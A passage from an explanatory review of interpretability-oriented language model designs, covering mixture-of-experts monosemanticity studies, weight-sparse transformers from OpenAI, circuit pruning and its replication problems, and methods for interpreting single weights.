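Monet's router evidently sorts text well enough for someone to remove much of a subject, which is useful. But the test removed all 57,162 Python experts, about 3.6% of the model's total, together. It would give the same result if each expert mixed loops, string handling and web servers, as long as these all occurred in Python. The number of experts removed was also a poor guide to the effect on performance. Removing 175,082 JavaScript experts, about 11% of the total, lowered the JavaScript score by only 9.1 points.

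The evidence that single experts are monosemantic consists of chosen examples. Some are impressive, such as an expert for chemical compounds and another for US states. One expert responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian", while another, labeled "Bay Areas", responds to it in place names. But in seven of the ten strongest examples for "Bay Areas", the expert responds to the word "Water", mostly in the names of water authorities, including one in the desert city of El Paso. These examples might share a broader theme, perhaps regional public bodies, but the label does not describe what the expert mostly responds to. Park and colleagues also had the model describe its own experts, but they acknowledge that how to evaluate these descriptions quantitatively is still an open question.

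### Later designs

Yang and colleagues trained small language models on written records of chess games and compared the models' internal units with facts about the board, which a computer can work out exactly from the moves. They used two measures, each running from 0 to 1. "Coverage" measures how well the best single unit detects each fact, averaged over the facts. "Reconstruction" measures how well one can rebuild the board from the units together.

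| Design | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 style | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary MoE, 8 experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet, PEER and SoLU all scored below the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues suspect that row-and-column routing lowered the results for PEER and Monet because it ties the experts' scores together. PEER scored poorly even though its experts have their own weights, which fits that explanation, but no experiment isolated the router's effect. The test used only chess records, a narrow kind of text, and scored one layer of small models. However, it compared the models directly against known facts, which the original Monet experiments did not do.

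The researchers' own design, MoE-X, scored best. Unlike an ordinary MoE, it uses ReLU inside the experts, so that many activations are exactly zero, and its router favors experts likely to have few active neurons. Counting those neurons directly would require running every expert, so the router estimates what fraction of an expert's neurons will have a positive input. The estimate uses the average and spread of the expert's weights, on the assumption that they are random draws from a bell curve, and it closely tracked the true count. Most of the benefit came from ReLU, which alone raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829. Coverage barely changed, so MoE-X was only slightly better than an ordinary MoE at giving each fact its own neuron.

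On ordinary text, MoE-X predicted about as well as an ordinary MoE of the same size. Yang and colleagues had a language model describe neurons and then judge, from the descriptions alone, which passages would activate them. They drew the passages evenly from weak to strong activations, which avoids the main weakness of the SoLU evaluation. On this test, the small MoE-X roughly matched SAE features from the small GPT-2. The medium MoE-X scored higher, but it is a larger model than the GPT-2 used for the SAE.

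*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) keeps PEER's single-neuron experts, each with its own weights, but removes their activation function. Each selected neuron multiplies its weighted input by a routing score and writes the result to the residual stream. The nonlinearity comes from the choice of neurons, so once a token's routing scores are known, the whole layer acts on that token as one matrix, which can be analyzed with standard linear algebra. A 1.2-billion-parameter model also performed better without an activation function, reaching a perplexity of 18.19, compared with 20.64 to 21.09 for three common activation functions.

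Schug studied interpretability only in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories, and looked at the whole set of neurons selected for a token, so the results don't show what a single neuron represents. The sets for the name "Max" resembled those for other names, and the sets for "dog" resembled those for other animals. For "wore", the nearest matches had no apparent connection. Giving the model the routing scores from a different noun moved its predictions moderately toward that noun's usual adjective, so the sets carry some factual knowledge.

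The design in *Mixture of Wide Experts* (November 2026) starts from the fact that the experts in an ordinary MoE layer run separately but all write to the same residual channels. The paper compares the design's learned coordinates with SAE features and with a random rotation of the coordinates. The rotation serves as a control because the design would not have made its own axes special if the rotated coordinates were just as easy to interpret.

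### Do ordinary experts already have single meanings?

Two papers from 2026 reached apparently opposite conclusions about MoE models that nobody had designed for interpretability. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that experts approach monosemanticity. They tested how well a simple classifier could detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, from a handful of neurons. One neuron was often nearly enough in MoE models, while the classifier usually needed more in ordinary models. MoE models that ran a smaller fraction of their experts per token did better. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, also beat an ordinary model from the same family that uses 7 billion.

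The comparison favors MoE models in some respects. Herbst and colleagues searched every expert in every layer for the best result, and they tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. A neuron could therefore score well while missing every instance of the concept that the router sent to other experts. They also described whole experts, using the passages on which each expert had the largest output. A language model could recognize new examples from most of these descriptions, but an expert's strongest outputs can again look cleaner than its full range of outputs.

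Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that single experts mix concepts and that the meaning lies in the sequence of experts a token passes through. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Herbst and colleagues also studied, colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, tokens that took the same path through nine middle layers often shared a meaning across languages. For example, "overseas" took the same path as two Chinese words for the same idea.

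A path is a much finer unit than an expert. With 32 experts per layer, nine layers allow about 35 trillion paths, so the tokens that share a path are bound to be a narrow selection. One concept may also be spread across many paths, which would make paths poor units for finding every use of that concept.

The two findings are partly compatible. An expert can receive many unrelated tokens, as Ye and colleagues describe, and still make a large contribution on only one kind, which is what Herbst and colleagues' descriptions capture. Herbst and colleagues do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic, and they allow that superposition between experts is possible. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) adds that, in every layer it examined, more than half of about a million SAE features each had a single dominant expert. That suggests many features are tied mainly to one expert, but the same expert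 could dominate thousands of them.

### Meanings stored in combinations

All of these designs run several units at once, so combinations of units could carry meanings that no single unit has. A commenter raised this objection to *Interpretable by Construction*, a forum post about a language model that builds on PEER and Monet. In the commenter's example, one unit active alone means "dog", another active alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". Cross-entropy loss rewards such codes because they let the model distinguish more things with the same units. They would also be easy to overlook, because a rater who sees the first unit respond to dogs and birds might approve it as an "animal" unit without noticing that the model uses it to tell particular animals apart.

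The post, whose model runs up to 12 experts per layer on each token, proposes a check for whether experts form a combined code. If two experts are each active on 10% of tokens and are independent, both should be active on about 1%. Structure in their joint activity beyond this prediction would be a sign of a combined code.

The check can be wrong in both directions. Experts for "hospital" and "surgeon" would be active together far more often than expected by chance, even if each had exactly one meaning. A combined code can also match the chance rate exactly. Suppose a layer distinguishes four equally common concepts, A, B, C and D, with one expert active for B and D and another for C and D. Each expert is active half the time and both are active a quarter of the time, as expected if they were independent, yet each is active for two concepts.

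Switching off one of two active experts would be more informative. If each has its own meaning, the model should lose one concept and keep the other. In the commenter's code, by contrast, switching off the "cat" unit would turn a bird into a dog.

Each expert in Monet is a pair of halves, and the design assigns meanings to the pairs. If all 262,144 experts in a layer had different meanings, each half would contribute to 512 of them. So even if the pairs were monosemantic, the halves, which hold the weights, would not be.

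## Weight-sparse transformers: removing most of the connections

SoLU and Monet limit which units are active on a given token. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead limited the connections between units. In an ordinary model, every neuron can read from and write to every residual channel (one coordinate of the residual stream). *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the team's bet that a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, will be simpler to understand.

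If the number of nonzero weights is fixed and neurons can be added with almost no penalty, superposition is less efficient than giving each feature its own neuron. In the earlier three-arrow example, two units stored three features. Writing those features into the layer takes five nonzero weights, one for A and two each for B and C, and reading them back takes another five. Three units with one feature each need only three weights to write and three to read.

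Putting two unrelated concepts on one neuron doesn't save connections either. Suppose each concept needs three incoming connections and two outgoing ones. Two separate neurons use ten connections in total. A shared neuron also uses ten, but its activation doesn't show which concept was present. Concepts that use some of the same channels can still save connections by sharing a neuron, so the limit on connections discourages mixing without ruling it out.

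As Leo Gao explains in the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, sparse weights have the further advantage of preventing interference weights, the misleading connections that can appear between features that are never active together.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code that larger OpenAI models had written. Most had eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The optimizer still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a zeroed weight can replace a surviving one if its update gives it a larger magnitude.

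The model starts dense, and the fraction of nonzero weights usually falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The researchers also added a dense table that predicts the next token from the current one alone, so that the few remaining weights aren't needed to store common pairs of tokens.

The models also have mild activation sparsity. Wherever a layer reads, computes or writes, only the largest quarter of the values pass through. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much gave a worse trade-off between performance and circuit size. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) relied on activation sparsity alone, in a small model trained on children's stories that keeps at most 8 of 8,192 neurons per layer active on each token. Given written descriptions of its neurons, a language model was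 86.6% accurate at judging whether they would fire, compared with 60.5% for the neurons of a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

### How the researchers find a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can still do the task. A circuit consists of nodes, which are neurons, channels inside attention heads, or points where a layer reads or writes a residual channel, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one residual channel and writes one residual channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

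The search gives every node an adjustable number. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, the search freezes the node's activation at its average over the training text. The model's weights stay fixed while an optimizer adjusts the numbers to reduce both the task loss and the count of working nodes. The abrupt switch between on and off has no useful gradient, so the optimizer uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead.

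The researchers then take the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The same nodes stay frozen on every prompt and at every token. The procedure also rescales and shifts the pruned model's final outputs, because pruning leaves its probabilities poorly calibrated. The researchers say it is unclear whether this correction is justified in general.

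### Closing a string and counting brackets

Python allows either single or double quotes around a string, but the closing quote must match the opening one. One weight-sparse model does this with two neurons and one attention head:

1. In the first MLP layer, a "quote detector" neuron is positive on either kind of opening quote. A "quote type classifier" neuron is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one.
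2. A later attention head compares a query from the last token with a key from each earlier token, and attends most where they match. The query is a positive constant and the key comes from the quote detector, so the head attends to the opening quote.
3. The head copies the classifier's value from that position to the last token. A positive value makes the model predict a closing double quote, and a negative value a single one.

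The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because 41 edges are few enough to check, the researchers hope that someone could find such a circuit by following the connections, without choosing a task first.

One node in the circuit keeps its meaning across the whole training distribution. Its activation is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose it as a good example and say only some nodes are this consistent.

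A node's positive and negative activations can also represent different concepts. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced a public viewer for OpenAI's model that labels the two signs separately. In its example, a neuron's strongest positive activations are on the keyword "for" and its strongest negative ones are on the function "sorted". This neuron seems to represent two concepts, whereas the quote node's signs are two values of one property. Lin and colleagues caution that nobody has fully validated the release.

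In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and the model uses the average as a measure of nesting depth. A later head predicts two brackets only if this value exceeds a threshold.

Averaging is a flawed way to count open brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and the unpruned model did. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on the long lists. These results are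 better evidence for the explanation than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used it to predict how the whole model would behave on new inputs. But the nodes in this circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

Averaged across the tasks, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The main measure of size is the number of edges, which favors sparse models. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges between them and a sparse model might have 20, but a reader has to understand the same number of units in both.

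In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image model and then trained it further to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognizing particular classes then had about three and nine times fewer weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because Zhang studied image models and milder sparsity. But it suggests that deleting weights from a finished model is no substitute for training with few weights, and that comparisons between circuits should count nodes as well as weights.

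Adding neurons and channels to a weight-sparse model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowered the loss and shrank the circuits, since each unit had fewer connections. Training on more text also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

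In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models. The researchers suggest that a little superposition within small groups of nodes may be useful to a network. Alternatively, their models may be too narrow, with thousands of units per layer where large SAEs have millions. They also think that dividing a weight-sparse model into experts could save computation and further discourage superposition.

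Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this inefficiency comes from the hardware. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second this way and about 60 trillion otherwise. Zeros scattered through a matrix break up the blocks, so the chip either multiplies by all the zeros or uses its slower units. Gao and colleagues therefore hope to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and study it to learn about language models in general.

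### Bridges to dense models

To connect their method to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP layer they placed a "bridge", a pair of learned maps that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They trained the system to make these translations accurate. They also ran hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and penalized any difference between a hybrid's predictions and the dense model's.

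The researchers then looked for a meaningful node in the sparse model, changed its activation, and carried the change over to the dense model. In one test, they gave the model a double-quoted string and set a quote-type node to the value it would have for a single-quoted string. The dense model's probability of a closing single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a node that tracks whether a line begins with a word such as "while" or "if" and therefore needs a colon at the end. The dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

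The tests used two hand-picked nodes and a four-layer dense model. The translated changes pushed the dense model in the expected direction, but it could still compute the answer in a different way. The researchers point out that each bridge amounts to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose features are the sparse model's activations. Bridges therefore raise the same concern that led the researchers to avoid SAEs, which is that an explanation may partly reflect the translation.

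### Whether the circuits describe the full model

A researcher in Anthropic's fellows program repeated the experiments on models trained on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the main result. The sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than a dense model's on two tasks, with a less consistent advantage on a third. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they did not show what the full model was doing.

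In one test, the researcher pruned a model for a nonsensical task. After a story opening such as "when Leo ran," the "correct" next word was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. Pruning can evidently assemble a behavior from the model's parts even when there is no reason to expect that behavior from the full model.

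Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. In the full model, an attention head attended to the name to choose a pronoun, but in the pruned model it attended equally to every token.

The clearest failure involved prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. That rule fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was correct on 81% of same-gender prompts. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun near-zero probability on same-gender prompts.

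Normalization layers explain part of the problem. Removing nodes shrinks the activations, and the final normalization scales up whatever is left, so a few nodes with a weak influence can determine the answer. When the researcher held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in a large model but worse in a smaller one, so this correction is not enough.

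Most of these tests set the removed nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though matching a pronoun to a name then took about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. A stricter test requires that an irrelevant node can be replaced by its value from any other text, and this was much harder for their early circuits to pass.

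The researcher concluded that the pruning method is at fault and that the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training works. No one has tested whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under a more faithful search. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for most circuits because it correctly predicted failures of the unpruned model.

### What single weights do across all text

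Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one MLP weight at a time to zero in the unpruned model and recorded where the model's predictions changed across a broad sample of text. A language model then looked at the places with the largest changes and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. One function returns true whenever the current token is "import" or "from".

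To score a function, the researchers kept the weight only where the function was true. With a good function, this should undo at least 75% of the damage caused by removing the weight everywhere. They then kept the weight only where the function was false, which should undo no more than 25%. They rejected functions that were true at more than half of all positions, because a function that was always true would otherwise score well for any weight. Finally, they tested the best function for each weight on new text, first on one sample and then, by a stricter standard, on ten.

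| Model | Weights passing on one sample | Weights passing the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. A workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives ranges that match the one-sample results, but the full paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. The order of the four models is more dependable than the exact rates, since changing the language model that wrote the functions moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points but left the order the same. The order also held among weights with similarly large effects, so it isn't explained only by single weights mattering less in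 dense models.

A label such as "detects digits" is accurate for one neuron that fires on numbers, but the method gives more detail. The neuron has nine incoming weights, and the functions for them distinguish single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. Another weight helps stop the model from closing a string too early. Functions that used only the current token failed completely for this weight, but a function that could use tokens up to eight positions back passed.

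Even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test. Some may have a simple role that these functions cannot express, such as responding to any mention of a person. The functions also describe only when a weight matters and not what it computes. The study therefore supports the claim that weight-sparse training makes a model's parts more readable, but it does not confirm any of the circuits that pruning found.

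### Extracting sparse units from a trained model

If sparse connections are what make circuits small, it would be much cheaper to add them to a model that already exists. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

The product AB has a row of new intermediate units between its inputs and outputs. Each unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. The method adjusts A and B alternately so that AB gives nearly the same results as W on activations from sample text.

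The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small's transformer blocks. The errors built up across layers and the loss was 3.90, but adjusting the remaining nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A model they trained sparsely from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text and the sparse training used 2.9 billion, though the 20.6 million excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

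The two methods gave circuits of broadly similar size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the sparsely trained model's circuits barely affected its performance or improved it, while the decomposed circuits remained necessary. But both models kept about 32% of the original number of weights, far more than the 0.1% in OpenAI's sparsest models, so the comparison doesn't test weight-sparse training where it is strongest. Yan and colleagues also decomposed only one matrix of a model with 27 billion parameters.

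The new units sit inside the model's linear maps, and the original neurons remain between those maps. A unit with few connections may therefore take input from neurons that still mix concepts. Yan and colleagues examined six units from a circuit for comparing numbers and found that four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, but they warn against assuming that every unit is monosemantic. The same matrix can have many sparse decompositions, so a different starting point or text sample could produce different units.
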